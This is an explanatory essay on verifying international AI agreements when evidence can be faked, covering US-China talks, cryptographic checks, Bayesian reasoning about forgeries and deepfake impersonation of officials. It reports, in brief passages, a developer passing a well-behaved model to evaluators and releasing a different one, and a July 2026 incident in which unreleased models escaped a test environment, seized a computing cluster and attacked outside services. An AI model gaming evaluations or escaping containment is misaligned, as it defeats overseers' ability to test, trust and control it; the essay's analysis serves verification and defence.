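# Verifying International AI Agreements When Evidence Can Be Faked

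## What treaty verification is and which AI commitments would need it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. The host is the state whose activities are being checked, and the monitor is the state or international body that checks them. The practice developed around nuclear and chemical weapons, where each side had good reason to doubt the other's word. Governments, companies and researchers now discuss agreements that would limit AI development or require states to disclose it, and these would raise the same doubts. A newer difficulty is that AI systems can produce convincing images, recordings and documents at very little cost, so a monitor has to ask whether its evidence is real, and a host can claim that real evidence of a violation is fake.

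A verification regime usually has five parts. The host makes a declaration, a formal statement of what it has or does, such as how many missiles are at a base or how much uranium is in a store. The monitor checks the declaration using national technical means, which are its own satellites and other remote intelligence. It also sends inspectors to count items and take samples. Cameras, seals and other sensors detect activity between visits. Finally, a body judges whether the findings amount to a breach.

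North Korea's first encounter with nuclear inspectors had most of these. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over several years. In February 1993 the agency's board saw satellite photographs, supplied by the United States, that appeared to show two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the undeclared operations. The board asked for access. North Korea refused, complained that the agency was relying on a hostile state's intelligence, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. In April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

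### The assurance problem

In 2025, an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats the remark as a case of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both prefer a deal to a race but fail to make one because neither can tell whether the other will keep it.

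A little arithmetic shows how demanding the problem is. Suppose a government would gain *b* if both sides paused, compared with both racing, and would lose *c* if it paused alone. Suppose too that racing is worth the same to it whatever the other side does. If it puts probability *p* on the other side pausing, then pausing is the better choice only when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

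If falling behind is four times as bad as mutual restraint is good, the government needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will comply. Verification helps by raising that confidence, *p*, when there is good evidence of compliance, and by lowering the harm from falling behind, *c*, when it gives early warning of a breach. A state that learns of cheating within weeks loses less than one that learns of it after two years.

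If either side's best outcome is to race while the other pauses, confidence in the rival's restraint makes cheating more tempting. Verification then works only if a would-be cheater expects to be caught and expects the deal to collapse as a result. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse lean towards the more favourable case, in which each side would pause if it were confident that the other would too. They point out that both governments have acknowledged the risks of AI, and suggest that if those risks become more salient, the lack of assurance could become the main obstacle to a deal. This is less reassuring to someone who thinks that a few months' lead in AI confers a decisive advantage.

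Nuclear verification methods carry over only partly to AI. AI's closest equivalent to uranium is compute, the chips and processing used to train and run models. Compute is countable and traceable, and a small number of firms make the most advanced chips. But inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far uranium has been enriched, whereas a computation leaves no physical trace on the chip that performed it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse raise a second problem, which is deciding how often to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can base the frequency of their visits on a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, because the relationship between training compute and the resulting abilities is poorly understood.

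### Commitments as claims that a monitor can test

No inspector could show that a promise to "develop AI responsibly" had been broken. To be verifiable, a commitment must make a claim about particular objects or events within a stated boundary and period. Most of the proposals under discussion rely on a few such claims, some of which are much harder to test than others.

The location of chips is the most straightforward claim to verify. A host might declare that 20,000 chips of a given type are in a given building, and a monitor could in principle go and count them, or rely on the chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress when Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse were writing, would have required location checks on advanced American-made chips to stop smuggling. Checking the declared chips does not show whether the host has others it never declared.

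The claim that no undeclared large training run took place is harder to verify. Training is the phase in which a model learns from data, and its size is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An agreement might ban runs above some number of operations, or require the host to declare them and test the model before going further. Inspectors would have to rule out undeclared runs across the whole country, and however many sites they inspect without finding a violation, one could still have taken place at a hidden data centre.

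The third claim is that the model a company deploys is the model that evaluators tested. A developer could submit a well-behaved version for testing and release a different one. A monitor with both files could compare them in seconds, but a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are among a company's most valuable secrets, and no government would want a rival's inspectors to copy them. Much of the cryptography in this field is designed to allow the comparison without revealing the weights.

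In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies added a more ambitious commitment to these. They signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, found the request vague. It also found that the letter lacked specific justification for its three main claims, which are that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good answer. IFP still thought some preparation was warranted, and it proposed a conditional version of pacing. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move chips and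 staff towards applying existing AI, or towards research that makes further automation safer.

This claim is hard to test because the same chips can run a customer's query in the morning and an automated experiment in the afternoon. A monitor would have to establish what the machines were doing as well as where they were. Much of the equipment needed for this does not yet exist, so IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing advanced models, to lead a consortium with industry that would prototype verification technology, arrange testbeds for AI hardware and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop national technical means for AI, meaning ways to monitor foreign compute without the host's help.

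### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but so far neither has made any of these commitments to the other.

In May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a first dialogue on AI. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because the generalist diplomats who ran the dialogue lacked technical capacity and had no authority over advanced models.

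At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to restart their AI dialogue, according to Chow's Asia Society analysis, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States had issued no parallel statement when the analysis appeared that summer. The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Trade talks are an odd setting for the dialogue because the offices with verification experience are in the arms-control parts of the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

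Xi's state visit to Washington followed, from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published accounts of the results that do not match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November 2026, and a communication channel for "AI incidents". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which was to meet again *by* November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua, China's official news agency, continued to use "AI".

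The difference may only reflect Trump's preference for "super intelligence" as a name for the whole technology. Researchers, though, use the word for a system far more capable than any human, and very few incidents would involve such a system. Neither government has published a definition that would settle which events belong in the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear both what sort of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The published texts don't make clear whether an American official would have to report that incident to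 Beijing.

In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who has led the talks for the American side, said the channel was still being built. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. On 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. EconoTimes described the November dialogue as yet to come. It is uncertain whether the dialogue then took place, since no English-language report of a session or a cancellation had appeared by early December.

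Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one official's account, not a joint text, and its scope is unclear. In a fuller quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), published by a small Pakistani technology site, Bessent refers first to "any military decisions" and then to autonomy in "major military actions", which is a much narrower category. Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

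*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the understanding came with no method of checking compliance and that neither side has explained how it will work. A good method is hard to think of, because a monitor would need access to a rival's command software, which no military grants. Even with that access, seeing an officer at a console would not show that the officer had decided anything.

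The arrangements of 2026 provide almost none of the five parts of a verification regime. The incident channel comes closest, since a warning is a kind of declaration, but the other side has no agreed way to test it. Each government has its own satellites and spies, but would have them without these arrangements. A body to judge findings looks furthest off. Asia Society's analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the agencies that know how to evaluate advanced models lack the power to decide anything, and the agencies with power cannot evaluate the models. CAISI, for example, works with American companies by voluntary arrangement and has no say over what they release, while China has no clearly empowered evaluator. An international body would also meet political resistance. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that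 "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither remark rules out the two countries checking each other, which is how Washington and Moscow verified most of their nuclear treaties.

### The basic tools

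Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. The proposals for AI verification rely on four ideas from cryptography to protect against both this kind of forgery and edited log files.

A *hash* is a short string that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, one of the standard procedures, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

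In a *commitment*, a host publishes the hash of a file but keeps the file secret. If the host later shows the file to a monitor, the monitor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. A country that publishes the hash of its list of data centres in January therefore cannot pass off a different list as the original in June. If the file's content is easy to guess, though, a rival can work it out from the hash. For example, if the file contains only the number of chips in a building, the rival can hash every number from one to a million and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

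A *digital signature* shows who vouches for a file. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Only the secret key can make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if someone has altered even one bit of the file, but it still passes if a thief used a stolen copy of the secret key or if the owner signed a file containing false information.

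A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls differ in colour, the friend is right every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The man becomes sure that the balls differ without learning which is red. Similarly, a host might prove that the model behind a published hash meets an agreed standard without showing anyone the model. In 2025 Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse judged that such proofs required too much computing power for all but narrow uses in AI.

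### Authentic records and true ones

All four tools work on files, but a treaty is about what happens in the world. For any piece of evidence, a monitor therefore has to determine separately whether the record is authentic, meaning that it comes from its stated source and nobody has changed it since, and whether what it shows is true and complete.

North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration was authentic, since it came from the North Korean government and nobody had tampered with it on the way to Vienna, but the samples indicated that it was wrong. A digital signature would not have made it more accurate. Similarly, a perfectly secure key on a camera would not reveal that the host had removed half the machines from a server hall the night before filming. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse ask for assurance technology that produces evidence of compliance which is "impossible to counterfeit". That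 is a reasonable goal, but a host can still deceive inspectors without counterfeiting evidence, by staging what a working instrument records.

Evidence can also be accurate even when it cannot be authenticated. A photograph that reaches a monitor through a chain of anonymous accounts, with its metadata stripped out, may still show a real data centre. A monitor that discards the photograph loses a lead that it might have confirmed with satellite images the same week.

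Completeness is the hardest part of the second question, because an omission leaves no file to examine. Suppose a host hands over records of ten training runs that really happened, each with a valid signature and a match to a hash the host published at the time. If there was an eleventh run, the ten records might not reveal it. To find it, the monitor has to look outside the records, at how many chips the host bought, how much electricity a site uses, or what an engineer who worked there is willing to disclose.

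## How evidence changes a judgement of compliance, and what cheap forgery does to it

Few pieces of evidence prove a violation by themselves. More often a monitor receives something suggestive, such as a leaked photograph of an undeclared server hall, and has to decide how much more suspicious of the host it should become. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer if the monitor can put rough numbers on two things. One is how likely cheating seemed before the photograph arrived. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the host is cheating than if it is complying:

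likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the host is cheating) ÷ P(evidence, if the host is complying)

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance of cheating means odds of 1 to 9, and the monitor updates them by multiplying:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however alarming the photograph looks. A ratio below 1 counts in the host's favour.

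### A worked example

Suppose the monitor initially believes there is a 10% chance that the host is cheating. If the host is cheating, there is a 60% chance that a genuine incriminating image will reach the monitor. If the host is complying, the chance is 2%, because an innocent warehouse occasionally looks like a data centre. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 2% = 30, so an image raises the odds of cheating from 1:9 to 30:9, a probability of about 77%.

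Suppose 100 of 1,000 hosts cheat, and images turn up against 60 of them and 18 of the 900 that comply. Of the 78 hosts with images against them, 60 (77%) are cheating.

Now suppose forgery becomes so cheap that each host, cheating or not, has a 0.3 chance of being the subject of a convincing fake image. Images, real or fake, then appear against 72 of the 100 cheats and about 283 of the 900 compliant hosts. The 72 include 12 of the 40 cheats that would otherwise have escaped notice. The genuine images are as reliable as before, but the monitor can't tell them from the fakes, so the likelihood ratio drops from 30 to 2.3, and the chance that a host with an image against it is cheating drops to about 20%.

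Finally, suppose the monitor has a check that passes every genuine image and stops 95% of forgeries. The chance of a fake getting through falls from 0.3 to 0.015, and an image that passes the check puts the probability of cheating at about 66%, most of the way back to 77%. It stays below 77% because compliant hosts far outnumber cheating ones, so even the few forgeries that get through affect a fair number of compliant hosts.

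| Situation | Chance of an image if cheating | Chance of an image if complying | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cheating, given an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgeries | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 77% |
| 0.3 chance of a forgery in either case | 0.72 | 0.31 | 2.3 | 20% |
| The same, with a check that stops 95% of forgeries | 0.61 | 0.035 | 17 | 66% |
| 0.3 chance of a forgery, against compliant hosts only | 0.60 | 0.31 | 1.9 | 18% |
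| 0.6 chance of a forgery, against compliant hosts only | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 10% |

All the inputs are invented. The calculation assumes that forgers act regardless of whether the host is cheating or whether a genuine image already exists. It also assumes that the monitor knows how common forgeries are, though in practice the monitor would have to guess.

The bottom two rows relax the assumption that forgers don't care whom they target. A third country that wants a treaty to collapse, or a member looking for an excuse to leave, has more reason to forge evidence against a compliant host, because there is no genuine evidence to leak. With the forgery rate still at 0.3, this targeting lowers the estimated probability of cheating only slightly, from 20% to 18%. At 0.6 the image is worthless, and the estimate stays at the 10% the monitor started with. At a still higher rate, an incriminating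 image would be a reason to think the host innocent. Forgeries aimed only at cheats, at a rate of 0.3, would raise the estimate to 80%, since even a fake would then be a sign of cheating. The 95% check still works well when forgers target compliant hosts, bringing the last two rows back up to 66% and 57%.

It is generous to assume that the check passes every genuine image. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026), a legal study of evidence at the International Criminal Court, points out that detection software can flag authentic footage as fake when someone has compressed or resized it. If the check wrongly rejected 30% of genuine images, the chance of cheating given an image that passed would still be about 62%. The bigger problem would be missed violations, because more than half of the cheats would have no image against them that passed the check.

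The model also gives no weight to a forgery that fails the check, but people find it hard to do the same. In the three experiments reported in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, deepfakes, including one of a person apparently confessing to a crime, still influenced participants despite a warning that the videos were fake. Analysts in a verification body may be better at disregarding a fake, but the ministers they report to will often have seen the video before they hear that it failed the check.

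A monitor could try to make up for weak images by collecting more of them. Four independent images with a ratio of 2.3 each would shift the monitor's judgement nearly as much as one did before forgery became easy. But images are rarely independent, because someone who has forged one can easily forge three more. A purchase record or a reading from a power line adds more evidence than a second photograph from the same anonymous account, because faking it would take a separate deception.

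### False accusation, false reassurance and denial

The same numbers show three different ways in which forgery can do harm.

A monitor that takes a forgery at face value makes a false accusation. If it still used the old likelihood ratio, it would put the chance of cheating at 77% instead of the correct 20%, and would do so for 283 innocent hosts in the imaginary thousand, up from 18. A forgery, such as a fake satellite image or a cloned voice, can also do harm without fooling the monitor. In *Deep Fakes*, an early law review article on many of these dangers, Chesney and Citron (2019) thought that the most capable governments' intelligence agencies were well placed to judge a suspected fake. They worried more about fakes that inflame public opinion, for example during a summit, until it is politically impossible for a government to make the deal it wanted.

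Forged evidence of compliance can falsely reassure a monitor. Suppose a host supplies a video tour of halls where the machines are switched off. Compliant hosts can supply a convincing tour 90% of the time. Cheating hosts can supply a genuine one 10% of the time, because their forbidden work is happening somewhere else. The likelihood ratio is one ninth, so the tour lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to about 1%. If cheats that can't supply a genuine tour can fake one four times out of five, the ratio rises to 0.91 and the probability should fall only to about 9%. A monitor that hadn't allowed for forgery would be reassured without good reason. The host knows exactly what the monitor hopes to see and has months to prepare the forgery.

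The last harm is denial, in which a host caught by genuine evidence calls it fake. In the example with unchecked forgeries, 355 hosts have an image against them, and 60 of these are cheats facing a genuine one. Each cheat can truthfully say that about four in five of the 355 are innocent. A cheat doesn't have to produce a forgery or show any flaw in the image, as long as other governments believe that forgeries are common. That belief would help cheats even if there were no forgeries.

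### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. They argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who have learned to doubt fake recordings can also doubt real ones. Public warnings could therefore make false denials more believable. Chesney and Citron offered this as a prediction, though, and whether such denials work is an empirical question.

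The largest test so far is a set of five online experiments that the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four US politicians, all no longer active in politics, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. The researchers then showed participants made-up replies from the politician, assigned at random. In one, the politician said that there is so much misinformation that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents for spreading a fake. In most of the experiments, a comparison group saw no reply.

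When a politician claimed that a written report was fake, support for the politician rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the share of people unwilling to support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose among independents and supporters of the other party as well as the politician's own side. When the evidence was a video, only one of the four tests showed a significant gain from denial. The politician blamed opponents in that test, which took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections.

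It is less clear that deepfakes had much to do with the gain. In the one experiment that also tested a plain denial, with no mention of misinformation, claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than the denial. The claim reduced belief that the politician had really made the remark only in the last experiment, which used a clearer question (about 36% believed it, down from 44%). So some participants may have forgiven the politician without believing the excuse. Similarly, a state on a treaty body could vote to protect an ally without believing the ally's story.

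A later study challenges the reassuring result for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that familiarity partly explained that result, since participants had rated half of the earlier videos as somewhat familiar. In early 2024, they showed 182 German speakers genuine clips of two American state legislators slurring their words. The participants, mostly students, were recruited online and were unlikely to know either politician. They then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the legislators 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, and about 3.0 after the apology. Participants who read the claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

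This shows only that denial works better for the politician than an apology. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so some of the gap probably reflects the damage done by apologising. Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with silence would be useful. Their analysis also attributes only about a sixth of denial's advantage to participants' doubts about the video. For one of the two clips, the average participant who had read the deepfake claim was close to undecided about whether the clip was real.

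Evidence from an actual conflict points the other way. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording, in which he and others made damaging remarks about the 2018 revolution, was made with AI. Investigators found that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) coded 105 of the most-liked comments under his post and found that 91% distrusted him and about 2% believed him. Some commenters thought he was a liar. Many others argued that no AI of the time could have produced the inside jokes and overlapping voices, an argument that is weaker now that AI has improved.

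Mohamed also looked at a recording from March 2024 that was in fact a deepfake, in which Sudan's army chief appeared to plan attacks on civilians. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust of the post that carried it, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. The most common reason was dislike of the person who posted it, and some commenters accepted the recording and defended what the general seemed to be ordering. Popular comments on a social network are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, but they suggest that people judged both recordings largely by which side they supported, so a denial may work best on an audience that already wants to believe it.

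None of this research tested states. A government judging a treaty violation has more at stake than a voter forming an impression of a politician, and it has more time and expertise to draw on. But states also have allies, who may welcome a reason to put off a decision. When Russia said that the 2018 chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, had been staged, it was addressing other governments as well as the public.

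### Venezuela and the boat strike video

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean. President Trump said the strike had killed 11 members of a Venezuelan gang who were carrying drugs, and posted aerial footage of a boat exploding. Within hours Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, said the video was made with AI. He had asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about the video, and he posted its answer as proof.

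According to the translation in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, Gemini's answer was that the video was most likely AI-generated. The reasons listed were an explosion that looked "almost cartoonish", stylised water, a lack of realistic detail and the word "UNCLASSIFIED" on the screen. The answer also included the caveat that the tools used to produce the video could not be identified with certainty, but Ñáñez presented the matter as settled.

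Gemini's answer was close to worthless as evidence, judged by its likelihood ratio. It would count as evidence of forgery only if Gemini rarely said such things about genuine footage, and there was no reason to think so. Real aerial video can also be grainy and lack detail. Military footage cleared for release would be expected to carry an "UNCLASSIFIED" label, though a forger could add one. Another chatbot, Grok, seemed to agree with Gemini. Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* reports that Grok told a user the "stylized explosions and unnatural water effects" suggested AI. But Grok also mentioned the Venezuelan claim, so it may have been repeating the minister's post. In that case, its answer would add no independent evidence to Gemini's.

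Reuters ran the footage through a manipulation detector, which found no sign of tampering. Stewart, Ali and Holland (2025) reported the result that day as an initial check and said that verification was continuing. Their caution was reasonable. When Trump posted video of another strike two weeks later, Reuters could not determine with its tool whether the video had been manipulated, because part of the picture was blurred (editor's note in Reuters, *M007-EEUU TRUMP ATAQUE LANCHA DROGA*, 2025).

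Stronger evidence came from San Juan de Unare, a fishing town on Venezuela's Paria Peninsula, where journalists from the independent Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo spoke to relatives and neighbours. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported that they confirmed the deaths of 11 men, eight from the town and three from nearby communities, when a boat bound for Trinidad was destroyed on 2 September. Families posted photographs and tributes online, and the Venezuelan newspaper El Nacional (2025) treated the names as a refutation of the government's story. A forger could make such posts, but inventing 11 missing men is much harder in a place where people know who has gone. Identification was still incomplete. The Associated Press reporter Garcia Cano, who went to the peninsula within days, told her editor, Wilber, that she had left without solid names because people were too afraid to speak.

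By then the government was already contradicting itself. On 3 September Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, condemned the strike on his television programme as an "illegal massacre" and called the American video "actually evidence against them", according to a translated script in Atlas News' *J006-VENEZUELA REACCIONES DIOSDADO CABELLO SOBRE LANCHA* (2025). He also told the state broadcaster that the footage appeared to be AI-generated, according to the Trinidadian paper's report on the families. On 11 September he said unambiguously that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people", according to a Reuters report that Baird Maritime published as *Venezuelan minister alleges*. He added that Venezuela had made its own inquiries in the towns and that none of the dead were gang members or drug traffickers.

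### What the denial achieved

News outlets around the world repeated Ñáñez's claim, sometimes in headlines such as The Daily Beast's *Trump Accused of Sharing Bogus Video of Deadly Drug Boat Strike* (2025). Reporters spent time checking the footage and finding experts to comment on it. No poll seems to have measured how many people believed him, so any effect on opinion is unknown. He may also have believed the claim himself, in which case he was misled by a chatbot and this was not an example of the liar's dividend.

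The claim that the video was AI-generated failed to serve Venezuela's interests. The government had a serious complaint that the United States had killed people at sea without trial, and the video was the best evidence for it. Venezuela could not accuse the United States of murder while insisting that the video of the killings was fake. It chose to make the accusation, and the AI claim was of no further use to it.

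The claim also did not address the video's actual problems, and a perfect deepfake detector would have judged the clip authentic without revealing them. Trump had posted an edited version. The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025) reports that members of Congress who saw a longer recording in December learned that two men had survived the first strike and clung to the wreckage for about 45 minutes before a second strike killed them. Footage of an explosion also could not establish who was on board. The Intercept (2026) reports that a senior officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff later told a classified briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking.

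A host accused of breaking an AI agreement would be in a better position than Venezuela, which was disputing a strike that the United States had itself announced. The host would be denying its own conduct, with no admission to contradict it and no reason to change its story a day later. A hidden training run also leaves no grieving families. The host could maintain its denial for months, and delay may be all it wants. Dashti makes this point about criminal trials, where a claim that a video is fake can force costly disputes between experts and slow the case down even if the judges never believe it. Making the claim takes no effort, but answering it may require the original file, the recording device and a forensic laboratory.

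Dashti would require the party offering evidence to show first where it came from. The objector would then have to give a concrete reason to doubt that particular item before the court ordered a closer examination. This would stop a bare "it could be AI", but Ñáñez's list of cartoonish explosions and stylised water might well have passed, since anyone can ask a chatbot for specific-sounding reasons. Dashti has to keep the threshold low because the court's statute forbids placing any burden of rebuttal on a defendant. A treaty could demand more, because states can accept such a burden when they sign, and a host that calls a picture of a building fake can usually let someone visit the building.

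## Messages between governments: impersonation and how senders are authenticated

A disputed phone call leaves much less to check than a disputed building, which an inspector can visit. The official who took the call has to decide whether the caller was genuine, sometimes during a crisis. AI can now copy a voice or a face well enough to hold a short conversation. In the known attempts to fool governments, though, the outcome usually depended more on how the impostor reached the target and whether anyone checked the impostor's identity than on the quality of the imitation.

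### What an impersonator needs

An impersonator needs a likeness of the person, a plausible way of making contact and usually something to discourage the target from checking. The likeness is now the easiest of these to obtain. A few samples of speech from interviews or voicemail are enough to clone a voice, according to *Deepfake voice*, a guide by the security vendor Avatier, and foreign ministers often give interviews. To discourage checks, the caller typically makes an urgent request and gives a reason to move to another app. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*, describes a Zoom call in which a fake prime minister of Singapore helped thieves take US$3.8 million from a man.

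An introduction from a real official can help an impersonator more than a convincing likeness. In autumn 2026, three of OpenAI's national security and strategy staff spent 17 minutes on a video call with the Russian comedians Vovan and Lexus, who were posing as senior Ukrainian officials. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026) broke the story. *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the comedians' account that they contacted a real Ukrainian official working in San Francisco, who offered to arrange the meeting. On the call, the OpenAI staff discussed military uses of AI and mentioned talks with the Pentagon about supplying Ukraine. OpenAI said it had investigated and concluded that the call was a prank. Vovan and Lexus were fooling politicians long before deepfakes were convincing, and they may not have needed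 one here because a real official had vouched for them.

### Fakes aimed at officials

On 19 September 2024 somebody tried a similar approach on Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His office received an email from a person claiming to be Dmytro Kuleba and asking for a Zoom call (Cluley, 2024, *Deepfake Ukrainian diplomat targeted US senator on Zoom call*). Kuleba had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month, which may have made an approach outside official channels seem less strange.

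The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba throughout the call, but his odd questions gave him away. GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle* recounts that he asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. He also brought up the coming American election, and the Senate's security office thought he was trying to bait Cardin into commenting on a candidate. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him it was a deepfake.

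The next summer an impostor used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the account appeared on the messaging app Signal in mid-June 2025 under the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". Signal encrypts messages but lets users choose any display name. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the impostor was probably after information or access to accounts. It warned all its embassies and consulates in a cable, which leaked to the press. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

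The same cable described a separate campaign, which industry investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers posed as a made-up State Department official, so there was no real person's voice to copy. They invited scholars, activists and former officials to a meeting and tried to get them to link an application that would have given the hackers access to their Gmail accounts.

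The Cardin call and the Rubio messages had no known diplomatic consequences, but two older impersonations that needed no AI did. In September 2023 Vovan and Lexus reached Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, by posing as a senior African Union official. She told them there was a lot of fatigue over the war in Ukraine. When they released the recording that November, her diplomatic adviser resigned.

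On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still holding out in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, then reached Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. According to Pakistani press reports, Zardari's staff had skipped some of the usual checks because of the tension, and the same caller had failed to get through to Rice because her staff had followed their procedures. Pakistani officials insisted that the call had come from a number at the Indian foreign ministry. A displayed number would not prove this, because callers can forge it.

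### Fakes aimed at the public

A fake broadcast to millions of people is easier to expose than a fake private call, because the person being imitated will soon hear about the broadcast.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms on the website of the TV channel Ukraine 24, and ran the same message on the channel's live news ticker. The head fitted the body badly and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky responded with a video of his own on the day the fake was posted, and no unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

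In April 2024 an audio deepfake on a video platform imitated President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines ordering his armed forces to act against China if it attacked. Chinese and Philippine ships were confronting each other in the South China Sea at the time, so the order was believable. The president's communications office announced on 23 April that no such directive existed. There is no public sign that Beijing acted on the recording.

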